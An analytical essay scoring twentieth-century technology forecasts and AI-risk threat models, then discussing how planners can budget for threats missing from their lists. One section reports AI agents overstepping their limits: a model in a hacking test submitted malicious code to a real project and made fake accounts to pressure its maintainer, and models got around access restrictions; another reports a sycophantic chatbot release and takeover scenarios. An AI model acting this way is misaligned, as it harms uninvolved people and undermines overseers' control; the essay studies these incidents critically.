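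Even that bound assumes that the five surveys are independent, but Kahn contributed to three of them and Pool to two. If the three books from 1967 and 1968 count as one case, three cases remain and the lower bound drops to 37%.

No formula corrects for how the surveys became well known. The 1937 report is known largely for what it omitted, so a sample that includes it partly selects for failure. It is also uncertain whether all five surveys failed, since Kahn and Wiener foresaw seven of nine technologies under the lenient coding.

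### Where the surveys did better and worse

The surveys left out 60–67% of the social changes and 27–40% of the technologies, although Bell thought society easier to forecast than technology. Part of the gap comes from the lists, because "high-performance materials" is much easier to match than "wider acceptance of divorce". The social figures also rest on only five developments, and the Commission's volume contains Kahn and Wiener's article, so those two sources overlap. Still, the gap is wide, and the forecasters themselves suggested a reason for it.

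At the Commission's second meeting, in February 1966, Fred Iklé said that "all the problems on our list are in the news media." He had studied demography in the 1940s, when most demographers already saw a population problem that the press denied or ignored. He suspected that the Commission was leaving out problems because its members did not encounter them every day, but admitted that he found it hard to think of any. At the first meeting, Paul Ylvisaker had complained that the members were not young enough and that they talked about young people "as parents do". Feminism and gay rights became regular national news only at the end of the decade, largely through the efforts of people the Commission had not invited.

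Forecasters did better where capability was rising and cost was falling steadily, as Albright found for computers and communication. But a steady trend helped only if it would continue even when people changed their behaviour. Birth rates and energy use had looked just as steady, and forecasters who extended those trends were badly wrong.

Trends also did little to help forecasters predict what would happen when two of them met. Donald Schon, a member of the Commission who studied innovation, compared technologies to weather fronts, which a forecaster can follow individually without being able to predict the turbulence where they collide. Medical imaging, the one technology all three surveys left out, fits this description. The CT scanner, which doctors first used on a patient in 1971, combined X-rays with a computer. A panel on medicine and a panel on automation could both have done their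 jobs well and still missed it.

Schon also noticed that machines were becoming personal. The big radio in the living room had given way to a transistor set that people could carry, and he expected "all sorts of appliances" to follow. He did not apply this idea to the computer, where it would have been an excellent forecast, and he said nobody could tell which appliance would be next or how soon.

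Forecasters usually described devices better than effects, as Wise found for an earlier period. But at the same meeting, Emanuel Piore, IBM's chief scientist, got the effect right and the device wrong. He insisted that technology was predictable, and Bell replied that no one yet knew what the laser would be used for. Piore gave the example that satellites would replace existing long-distance communication within 35 years and that sending data this way would change how people lived. By 2000, most traffic between continents instead travelled as pulses of laser light through glass fibres on the seabed.

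Between the 1930s and the 1960s, the main failure in these forecasts shifted from leaving technologies out to misjudging them. On the strict reading, the 1937 report left out eight of its twelve technologies and misjudged two, while the RAND poll left out two of nine and misjudged five. By 1964, engineers had computers, satellites, reactors and lasers, so a panel was unlikely to overlook them and much more likely to give them the wrong role. Longer lists also made omissions less likely. Kahn and Wiener named a hundred innovations, whereas the 1937 report singled out thirteen.

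Leaving out a development causes a different problem for planners than misjudging its effects. The 1937 report gave its readers no reason to think about atomic energy. Readers of the RAND poll would have thought hard about computers, but might have prepared for the mass idleness that the automation panel feared instead of the widespread use of desktop computers.

### Hindsight in the lists

Both lists were made in hindsight, and their makers had their own purposes. According to *Engineers Proclaim Top Achievements of 20th Century*, the Academy described its project as part of an effort to show the public that engineering was important and exciting. It also judged achievements by how much they improved the quality of life, which excludes anything that mainly did harm. Its list includes nuclear technology as a source of electricity but leaves out nuclear weapons, which only 19% of Americans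 called a change for the better when Pew asked about them. Omitting harmful technologies is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to know how well surveys warn of danger.

Two of the Commission's best warnings get no credit in the count for this reason. At the first meeting, the oceanographer Roger Revelle said that the air in 2000 would contain about 25% more carbon dioxide than in 1900, which was almost exactly right. He added that temperatures might rise by a few tenths of a degree or by three or four degrees, depending on processes that scientists did not yet understand. The world warmed by more than half a degree over the century. But Revelle gave these figures only to illustrate different kinds of forecast, and Bell closed the session straight afterwards. At the second meeting, one working group raised the possibility of a worldwide plague that modern communications would help spread.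 AIDS, which doctors first described in 1981, had killed millions of people by 2000.

The Academy praised petroleum and gas as the fuels that "energized the 20th century", but did not include climate change on its list. A committee meeting today might well count those fuels' effect on the climate among the century's decisive developments. The verdict on a forecast can therefore change long after its target date, as people change their minds about what mattered.

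People also disagree at any one time about which developments matter most. In another 1999 survey, the Pew Research Center asked people to name America's greatest achievement of the century in their own words. Space exploration was named by 18% and the internet by 1%, whereas the Academy ranked them twelfth and thirteenth. Weighting the table by the public's answers would make the surveys of the 1960s look better, because they at least predicted the Moon landing. It would also make the failure to predict the Soviet collapse look trivial, because only 1% named the end of the Cold War.

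The rule that excludes existing technologies may be too severe. In the National Academy of Engineering's *The Past Half Century of Engineering* (2015), the engineer Robert Lucky asked which of the same twenty achievements someone could have foreseen in 1914. Four of the top five were already well under way. He thought that highways, household appliances and mechanised farming followed fairly naturally from what existed, that computers and space travel were perhaps vaguely foreseeable, and that the integrated circuit, the internet and the laser were complete surprises. Lucky was judging in hindsight and did not check any forecasts from 1914, so he may have overestimated what people could have foreseen. But his sorting suggests that much of the century's change came from the spread of known machines. A survey that said cars and electricity would keep spreading would have been useful, but it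 would earn no credit in this count.

None of the three codes fits a forecaster who expects to be surprised, either. Hedley Donovan, the editor-in-chief of Time Inc., told the Commission in 1966 that he could sketch an orderly model of how the media would develop, but he suspected that "some schoolboy, now fourteen years old" would have an idea in 1981 that mattered more than anything Donovan could project. Tim Berners-Lee, who was ten at the time, wrote a forerunner of the World Wide Web in 1980.

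A fairer test would have different people choose the developments, find the passages and code them. Historians and specialists from several countries would draw up the list without seeing any of the surveys, include harms as well as achievements, and describe every development at a similar level of detail. Other researchers would extract the relevant passages from the complete texts, and at least two coders would judge each passage without knowing who wrote it or when. The coders would also receive decoys, such as the hovercraft, which the media theorist Marshall McLuhan expected to make the wheel and the highway obsolete by 2000. If they rated the decoys "foreseen" about as often as the real developments, the coverage rate would mean very little.

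The researchers would need dozens of surveys drawn from library catalogues, including forgotten ones. They would also need a sample of newspapers from each year to show what ordinary readers already expected. Even then, the coders would know how the century turned out. Only surveys written now can avoid that problem, and only if their authors deposit them with a rule stating who will list the decisive developments and when.

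## What forecasts of AI risk have missed so far

Forecasts of AI risk are harder to score than the surveys of the 1960s because most of the disasters they describe have not happened yet. LessWrong's page *Threat Models (AI)* gives the researcher Rohin Shah's view that a threat model should ideally combine two accounts. The first is of how people come to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental task a person can, and the second is of how AGI then causes an existential catastrophe. By late 2026 there was enough history to test the first account, but the second could be tested only against the smaller harms that had already appeared.

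### Where powerful AI was supposed to come from

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom expected AI research to produce the first machine far more intelligent than people, though he also took other routes seriously. He thought that a system at human level would probably pass far beyond it within hours, months or a few years. He warned that a system with a badly specified goal might behave well for as long as it needed its makers' approval, then gain a decisive lead over everyone else. By late 2026 no company or system had such a lead. The most capable AI systems were language models, which learn from huge amounts of human writing, and several companies sold rival versions.

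In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson assumed instead that engineers would scan individual human brains and run them as software before anyone could write an equally capable AI. Employers could copy these emulations, or "ems", at will, so wages would fall to roughly the cost of running one. Ordinary humans would lose their jobs and live on their investments, which might not be safe if the em economy became unstable. In 2024 scientists published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and nobody has emulated one. Hanson's assumption excluded the kind of AI that arrived, though he could reply, as Kahn did, that he was only working out what would follow from it. His point about copying still applies, since a company can run thousands of copies of one model.

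Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI would come as a growing collection of services, each built for a limited task. He expected automated AI research to improve these services, and general-purpose agents to offer customers little that the services couldn't. He worried more about misuse and disruption than about an AI pursuing its own goals. As he predicted, companies sell AI as a service, and AI does a growing share of AI research. But a single model now translates, writes code and answers medical questions, and agents have become one of the industry's main products.

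In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, assumed that AI would not make a sudden leap. Instead, businesses and governments would gradually hand more decisions to machine learning systems. Because these systems are good at raising whatever people can measure, they might persuade users instead of informing them, or raise reported satisfaction without improving anyone's life. Some might also learn to seek influence, behave well while that helped them gain it, and fail together in a crisis once people depended on them. Machine learning has spread gradually, roughly as he described. He gave no dates in 2019, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now thinks an AI takeover could happen within six to twelve months and wants a pause.

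Bostrom and Hanson understandably left out language models. Google engineers introduced the transformer, the design behind these models, in 2017, so the omission resembles forecasters' omission of nuclear fission in 1937. In *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, Gloor (2023) thinks it would be a lot to expect anyone to have singled out this kind of AI before OpenAI's GPT-2 appeared in 2019. He believes a public awakening like the one ChatGPT caused became foreseeable between GPT-2 and GPT-3, which came out in 2020.

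### Two scenarios with dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of the future, in August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT. In the story, programs that predict text become chatbots, chatbots improve their answers by writing notes to themselves, and companies then arrange many AI agents into what he called bureaucracies, in which one agent checks another's work. The main harm before 2026 comes from AI propaganda and censorship, which split the internet into separate systems for different ideological groups.

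*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) gives an outside reader's grades for the forecast's 35 predictions about 2022 to 2024. Nineteen were totally correct, nine were ambiguous or partly correct, and seven were wrong. The totally correct share fell from seven of nine for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of sixteen for 2024. The predictions looked at most about three years ahead, so their score cannot be compared with hit rates for forecasts of ten years or more.

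Kokotajlo reviewed his essay's forecasts in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, but the actual number is over a billion. He overestimated how fast companies could build chip factories. He predicted roughly when agents would arrive, but he expected developers to train language models on games such as Diplomacy, and they instead used problems in mathematics, coding and web research.

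Kokotajlo thought he had "basically missed" on propaganda, though he added that nobody outside the bot farms and platforms can measure it well. One reader of the interview defended the prediction, arguing that flattering chatbots and recommendation systems shape opinion in subtler ways. That reading is generous, like the one that credits Buckminster Fuller with predicting Bitcoin. The essay also described a visible split into rival technologies, which did not happen. Kokotajlo was mostly right about how AI would develop but mostly wrong about the harm it would do first, so his essay's accuracy would have been little help to someone choosing which dangers to prepare for.

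He then led the team behind a second scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It describes a leading American company that automates coding and then AI research while racing a Chinese rival, and reaches superhuman AI during 2027. In one ending, the race continues and AI that does not share human goals takes over, while in the other, people slow down and keep control. The team considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later.

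The scenario's authors have graded its pace several times. The table lists their grades beside Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it for coding.

| Date | Progress compared with the scenario | Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | About 65% as fast | 2029 |
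| April 2026 | No new figure | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | 70–90% as fast | November 2027 |
| November 2026 | AI-driven speed-up five months ahead | No comparable figure |

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) was the first assessment of that forecast, and it followed a year in which the forecasters had moved their expected dates later. By mid-2025, the best model had scored 74.5% on a standard test of programming ability, below the predicted 85%. Two months after the assessment, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reported that the dates were moving earlier again. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had raised the estimated pace of AI progress.

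The November reversal followed a report from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI had multiplied the pace of progress by about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%, even in their most aggressive model. All of them now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development.

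That grading was a self-assessment, but an outside comparison points the same way. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found "AI 2027" among the most accurate forecasts of the past eighteen months, though it was too cautious on revenue. The scenario projected annual revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company by September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. The researchers anticipated the development, but their date now looks 28 years too late. Planners can correct that kind of error as evidence comes in.

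Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to dispute the record of the "AI 2027" scenario. He looked at the longest tasks, measured in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time. In the scenario, these tasks are more than a hundred times as long as the ones he derives from either company's real work. His figures and METR's measure different things, since AI can speed up research a good deal by doing many short tasks. But his figures make it risky to conclude from a single index that the scenario's pace is right.

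Its political forecasts did worse. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that China has apparently not consolidated its AI projects, contrary to the forecast for mid-2026, and that the largest numerical error concerned public attention. The forecast was that many more people would name AI as an important problem, but the survey chosen to measure this showed no increase. The update now doubts that the survey was a good measure.

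### Confinement and commercial release

For years, people who worried about AI asked whether a very intelligent system could talk or hack its way out of a sealed computer. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute now called MIRI, played a confined AI in two text conversations and persuaded both opponents to let him out. Bostrom discussed how to build such a "box" and how to detect attempts to escape it.

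Companies then connected AI to the outside world themselves, without having to be tricked into it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Microsoft added a related model to its search engine the following February, and within weeks OpenAI began letting ChatGPT browse the web and use other companies' services.

Gloor wrote in 2023 that, to his knowledge, no one had highlighted a path in which companies would roll out helpful tools for profit and put them online, and safety groups would set up tests, but it would be hard to make a failed test lead to an actual slowdown. He thought that people who saw this coming could have started earlier on shared tests, tied to an agreed trigger for slowing the whole industry.

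Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI risk, replied that something like this had always been among his default scenarios. In a 2015 survey of responses to AI risk, he and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had discussed the financial incentive to deploy increasingly sophisticated systems until one reached general intelligence, and they expected confinement to be of limited use because of that incentive. A diagram in Sotala's 2018 book chapter showed escape from confinement as only one of the ways an AI could get free, and an irrelevant one if its owners had released it. He conceded that he had missed some key details, such as the practice of releasing one widely applicable model to everybody.

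Drexler also argued, in a section of his 2019 report, that competitors would not keep valuable AI sealed off. Bostrom imagined AI spreading gradually through vehicles, robots and armies, and causing fewer accidents as it improved, until people concluded that smarter AI was safer. But in his story, researchers still test the decisive system in a sealed environment before releasing it.

If any mention counts, the field foresaw the commercial release of general AI, but that standard is too easy for a literature this large. LessWrong's page on threat models lists about a hundred posts. If a hundred writers each publish a story with an independent 2% chance of matching events, there is an 87% chance that at least one story will match. Readers learn little from such a match unless they could have picked out that story beforehand.

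Sotala's forecast passes that harder test better than most because he named a cause, profit, that any reader could have checked against how software companies behave. It failed to spread for more ordinary reasons. One person told him they had bought the 2018 book when it came out and read a good part of it, but had never seen his chapter, the 22nd, which he had also put online. More readers might not have helped, since Betty Friedan's best-seller had far more and still had not put women on the Commission's agenda.

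So a development can be *foreseen* in one person's work but *misjudged* or *absent* in his field's plans. Sotala's paper is an encouraging sign that good forecasting is possible, but the field's plans are a better measure of how well it was prepared. Few people had planned for general AI that its makers would sell to anyone with an internet connection. The comparison with fission doesn't excuse this failure to plan, because the incentive was public knowledge.

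Gloor suspects that such misses happen because forecasters follow one quantity and forget that people will react to it, so the future they predict makes no sense as a whole. He himself overestimated how much lockdowns would change the course of the Covid epidemic because he forgot that people who hear about crowded hospitals stay at home without orders. The Census Bureau and the energy forecasters made much the same mistake about births and electricity. Gloor thought that people concerned about AI had likewise failed to expect ChatGPT to alarm the public. But forecasters who correct for this mistake can overestimate the public's reaction, as the survey on public attention suggests.

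### Tools that began to act

In *Memo on the grain of truth problem* (December 2024), the forecaster Nuño Sempere gave short reasons why well-known frameworks for thinking about the future of AI had failed. He faulted Hanson because AI did not first arrive as digital copies of particular people, and Drexler because language models turned out to be generalists. He faulted Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) because progress had been continuous and nanotechnology had not appeared. He criticized Bostrom and MIRI on the grounds that AI was so far "much more of a tool (Google maps) than an agent (James Bond)".

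His title refers to a problem in probability theory. Forecasters can use Bayes' rule to shift belief between hypotheses as evidence arrives, but a hypothesis that starts at zero probability stays there. If someone in 2016 gave 60% to a single self-improving machine and 40% to brain emulation, the success of chatbots could change the split, but the two would still add up to 100%, and no amount of evidence would lead to the right answer. Sempere's list shows that this happened to several able people in turn. His verdicts were also forecasts of a kind, since they implied which dangers a reader could now take less seriously, and his verdict on Bostrom held up for less than two years.

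In July 2026, while testing how well AI models could hack, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, as AISI (2026) describes it, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI reported that no real-world harm resulted.

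In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though to a lesser degree.

Anthropic disclosed milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026). Claude models had run commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on their own web access. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on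 US government websites* (2026) reports that one model sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

How common such behaviour appears depends heavily on where people look. It occurred in nine of AISI's 43 runs (21%), but AISI had given the model internet access, switched off its safeguards against hacking and asked it to hack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a search of about 481 million records of tests, training and internal use, which found four cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems and no others of similar severity. However, most of those records gave the model no opportunity to do so, since only 9.2 million showed enough sign of internet access for a closer review.

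Sempere's description of AI systems as tools was right in December 2024, when few people used agents for anything important, and he had qualified it with "so far". By October 2026 the word no longer fit, because some systems were creating false identities to finish a task. Bostrom's picture of a single machine with a long-term plan didn't fit them either, because they were pursuing goals that someone had just given them, by means nobody had approved. The fair code for Bostrom's warning about agents has moved from doubtful to at least *misjudged*, and a lenient judge could now call it *foreseen*, though it may change again in another two years.

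The incidents also partly justify the old interest in confinement. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its hacking tests, and Anthropic has restricted some access during its own testing. In the four cases that Anthropic found in its records, its evaluation partner had told the models that they had no internet connection, but a configuration error had left them online. The early debate paid little attention to this kind of failure.

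### Flattery and emotional dependence

AI models were flattering users before flattery had a prominent place in AI companies' safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities that developers watch for. On 15 April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to focus on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It dropped persuasion from the list and said it would handle that risk through other policies.

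Ten days later OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version praised foolish plans and encouraged users' anger and doubts, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company said it had given too much weight to users' thumbs-up ratings. Some of its testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but none of the tests it used to decide on the release specifically measured flattery. This is close to the first of Christiano's two failures, in which a system raises a measurable number at the expense of what people wanted.

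Users' emotional attachment made GPT-4o hard to withdraw. When OpenAI replaced the model in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a friend, and the company restored it for paying customers. In October, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million of some 800 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The company did not add emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models until then.

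All of this was already known. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum was startled to see people confide in ELIZA, a simple program that turned their statements into questions. Researchers had been measuring flattery in language models since 2022, and "AI 2027", published three weeks before the faulty update, describes the leading company's model as "often sycophantic". But specialists mostly studied flattery as a source of false answers or an early sign of worse deception, and focused less on how it might affect a lonely or unstable person over several months.

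OpenAI's framework left out emotional dependence, and the company's other teams had no test for it either. OpenAI could answer that it chose to limit the framework to severe harm and left emotional dependence to those teams. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025.

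### Coding the six accounts

The table uses the same codes and layout as the earlier count and covers five developments that had become important by late 2026. "Release" means selling general AI to the public and connecting it to the internet.

| Account | Language models | Release | Agents that overstep | AI speeding up AI research | Flattery and dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | absent | misjudged | misjudged / foreseen | misjudged / foreseen | absent |
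| Hanson, 2016 | absent | absent | absent | misjudged | absent |
| Drexler, 2019 | misjudged | foreseen | misjudged | foreseen | misjudged |
| Christiano, 2019 | absent | foreseen | misjudged / foreseen | absent | misjudged / foreseen |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | – | foreseen | misjudged | misjudged | misjudged |
| "AI 2027", 2025 | – | – | misjudged / foreseen | foreseen | misjudged / foreseen |

Some of the codes for flattery need explaining. Drexler saw that a system trained to get its advice accepted might mislead people. Kokotajlo expected chatbots to talk about their feelings in whatever way their training rewarded, but he told Collier he deserved little credit for what followed. In "AI 2027", a tenth of Americans consider an AI a close friend, but not until 2027.

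In eight of the 27 pairs of an account and a development (30%), the account leaves the development out. In five to eleven pairs, it foresees the development and gets its role right, a coverage rate of 19% to 41%. The surveys of 1937 to 1967 left out 38% to 49% and had a coverage rate of 20% to 42%. The coverage rates are similar partly by luck, since coding a few cases differently would move either range by several points. Half of the absences come from Hanson, who did not set out to write about risk.

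This count is also weaker than the earlier one. No outside body has listed AI's decisive developments, so the five come from the gradings, incident reports and arguments that the accounts provoked. The last two forecasters looked only a few years ahead. Fame distorts the sample in the opposite direction from 1937, because people still read Kokotajlo's 2021 essay largely for what it got right, while nobody reads or grades dozens of less accurate scenarios from the same years.

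The two most recent accounts in the table mention all five developments, as does Drexler's, though Drexler gave three of them the wrong role. Once writers had AI systems to look at, they seldom left a development out completely, much as the RAND panels of 1964 seldom overlooked a machine that engineers had already built.

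## How to prepare for AI threats when the list is probably incomplete

An organisation that prepares for AI risk divides its effort among the threats it takes seriously. Even good forecasters leave some developments out, so part of that effort should probably go to threats not on its list. The right amount depends on how incomplete the list is, which people are bad at judging.

### Why lists feel complete

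*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment that the same three psychologists published in 1978. College students looked at a fault tree, a diagram that branches from a failure to its possible causes, for a car that won't start. The full tree had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief, plus one for "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Two other groups saw trees with three of the six named branches missing. The instructions warned every group that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

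A student who noticed the missing causes should have counted them under "all other problems". The last column of the table shows how large that category should have been, based on the answers of people who saw the full tree.

| Group | People | Gave to "other" | Should have given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full tree | 93 | 7.8% | – |
| Students, no starting, ignition or mischief branch | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
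| Students, no battery, fuel or engine branch | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, full tree | 13 | 6.0% | – |
| Mechanics, no starting, ignition or mischief branch | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

People assigned most of the missing branches' share to the branches they could still see. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought cars were less likely to fail to start. An incomplete list can therefore hide part of the danger and make the whole danger look smaller.

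With the same three branches missing, the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", while the students moved only 16%. This suggests a bigger difference than Slovic and colleagues describe when they call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully. AI specialists may likewise do better than the public, but unlike mechanics, who have seen many cars that wouldn't start, they have no past AI catastrophes to learn from.

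The groups were small, and forgetting is only one explanation. Some people may have assumed that whoever drew the tree had included the important causes. Later experiments found that people, including leading experts in decision analysis, also lean towards dividing their estimates evenly across whatever categories they are given. If so, people who know the same facts will give different estimates depending on whether a risk register has ten entries for misuse and one for everything else, or the reverse.

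Broad categories can make a list feel complete too. Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, says that a taxonomy dividing AI risks into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs "likely includes all plausible threat models" of existential catastrophe from AI. That may be true, because almost anything that could go wrong fits under one of the four headings, but such broad headings give a planner little guidance.

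### Why evidence does not repair the list

Bayes' rule only shifts belief among hypotheses already being considered, so updating can look like learning even when the true explanation is missing. Suppose a safety team sees strange activity in an AI system's logs and gives 70% to misuse by a customer and 30% to a software fault, but the real cause is something else. The next piece of evidence had a 1% chance of appearing if a customer was responsible and a 2% chance if the software was at fault. After updating, the team gives 54% to misuse and 46% to a fault, but it is no closer to finding the real cause.

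However, the team had a clue that its list might be wrong, because its own figures had given the evidence only a 1.3% chance of appearing. One partial remedy in *Memo on the grain of truth problem* is to notice when something happens that all of the forecasters' hypotheses made improbable. A single surprise of this kind proves little, since unlikely things do happen, but several in a row suggest that the list is wrong.

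Another remedy is to keep some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above". The philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn worked out rules for doing this. When someone proposes a new hypothesis, its probability comes out of the catch-all, and the older hypotheses keep their proportions to one another. A planner with 60% on misuse, 30% on loss of control and 10% on the catch-all might give a newly described threat 4%, which later evidence can raise, and leave 6% for whatever is still missing.

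*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that this method loses the standard guarantee that someone with enough data will eventually settle on the true hypothesis. It offers a modified version that keeps a form of the guarantee. The flaw has limited importance for disaster preparation, since a threat may do its damage long before anyone has that much data.

### A worked example

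The residual is the share of expected harm that comes from threats nobody has listed. Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up over all harms. Suppose a planner puts the residual at 10% and divides the other 90% among listed threats, the largest of which accounts for 40% of the total. The planner can take only one of two measures. Measure A works only against the largest threat and removes 80% of its expected harm, or 32% of the total. Measure B removes 30% of the expected harm from every threat, listed or not, so A is slightly better.

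If the planner decides that the residual is larger, the listed threats must account for a smaller share of the harm. If their relative sizes stay the same and the residual is *r*, the largest threat accounts for 40% × (1 − *r*)/0.9 of the harm, so A removes about 35.6% × (1 − *r*). B still removes 30%, so it is the better choice when *r* is above about 15.6%. At a residual of 30%, A removes about 25%.

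This assumes that B works as well against unlisted threats as against listed ones. If B does nothing against unlisted threats, it removes only 21% of the harm at a residual of 30%. A is then better at any residual, because both measures lose value in the same proportion as the residual grows.

B can match A without being equally effective against every threat. If unlisted threats account for 10% of the harm, B matches A by removing half of that unlisted harm. If they account for 30%, B needs to remove only 13% of it, and at 50%, only 6%. The more harm a planner thinks the list has missed, the less effective a general measure has to be to be worth funding.

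The result also depends on how concentrated the harm is. If the largest threat started at 60% instead of 40%, B would not overtake A until the residual reached about 44%.

### How large the residual might be

The surveys of 1937 to 1967 left out 38% to 49% of the decisive developments, and the six accounts of AI risk left out 30%. These figures count developments and don't measure harm. People probably list the worst dangers they can think of first, which would lower the share of harm that comes from unlisted threats. But people also prepare less for threats they haven't listed, so those threats may do more damage.

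Incident records can also be used to estimate the chance that the next incident will be of a new type. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good found that this chance is roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If an organisation has recorded 50 serious AI incidents, and ten of them are the only example of their type, the chance is about 20%. This assumes that future incidents will come from the same mix as past ones. AI systems keep acquiring new abilities, so the true figure is probably higher. The estimate also gives small and large incidents equal weight.

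A third way to estimate how many threats are missing is to have two teams list threats without consulting each other. Suppose one team lists 20, the other lists 15, and ten appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's threats. If it also found about half of all threats, there are about 30 in total. The two lists together contain 25, which leaves about five that neither team thought of. Ecologists count fish this way, and software engineers use the method to estimate how many bugs two inspectors have missed. Teams that have read the same papers will agree more often than independent teams would, so the number of missing threats is probably higher than five.

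Some researchers prefer not to assign a probability to what their list leaves out. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which combines competing theories to judge whether AI systems are conscious, acknowledges that its list of theories is incomplete. It considers reserving some probability for an "Unknown Theory X" but objects that it is unclear how much to reserve or what such a theory would predict. It also argues that the more general entries on its list cover many theories that nobody has thought of yet.

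The question about predictions is a serious problem for someone updating beliefs, but it matters less for someone dividing a budget, who needs only a rough size for the residual, the share assigned to unlisted threats. A planner who doesn't choose a figure has in effect chosen zero, because all the effort then goes to listed threats. None of these methods can distinguish a residual of 15% from one of 35%, so the choice between A and B remains open.

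### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for choices in which people can't agree on the probabilities. The usual approach is to agree on a forecast and then pick the strategy that does best under it. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that under deep uncertainty this leads either to deadlock, because the parties never agree on the forecast, or to a plan that fails when the forecast is wrong. Lempert's method starts from the strategies and looks for the conditions in which each one fails:

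1. The people involved agree on what they want to achieve, which actions they can take, what they are unsure about, and a model that connects these.
2. Analysts run each strategy through hundreds or thousands of combinations of the uncertain quantities. Each combination is one possible future, and nobody has to say how likely it is.
3. They collect the futures in which a strategy fails and search for a few conditions that most of them share.
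4. They revise the strategy to cope with those conditions, often by adding a warning sign that triggers a change of course, and run it again.
5. The decision-makers compare the strategies that remain. Only now do they have to judge probabilities, and only for the conditions that would change their choice.

In a 2012 study of the Colorado River, RAND's analysts found that the existing rules for sharing its water failed mainly in futures that combined a lower average flow with a long drought. Officials could then debate how likely those two conditions were instead of debating the region's whole future climate.

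The worked example is small enough to treat in the same way. The uncertain quantities are the residual and the share of unlisted harm that B removes. The table shows the share of total expected harm that each measure removes in each of nine futures.

| Residual | Measure A | B, if it removes no unlisted harm | B, if it removes 15% | B, if it removes 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32.0% | 27.0% | 28.5% | 30.0% |
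| 30% | 24.9% | 21.0% | 25.5% | 30.0% |
| 50% | 17.8% | 15.0% | 22.5% | 30.0% |

A is better in five of the nine futures. Analysts who use the method often look instead at regret, the gap between a strategy's result and the best available result in the same future. A's largest regret is 12.2 percentage points, in the bottom right corner, where the residual is large and B works well against it. B's largest regret is 5 points. Someone who mainly wants to avoid a big mistake would choose B, even though A does better in more futures. If each measure's effect is proportional to the money spent on it, putting 30% of the budget into A and 70% into B keeps the largest regret below 4 points.

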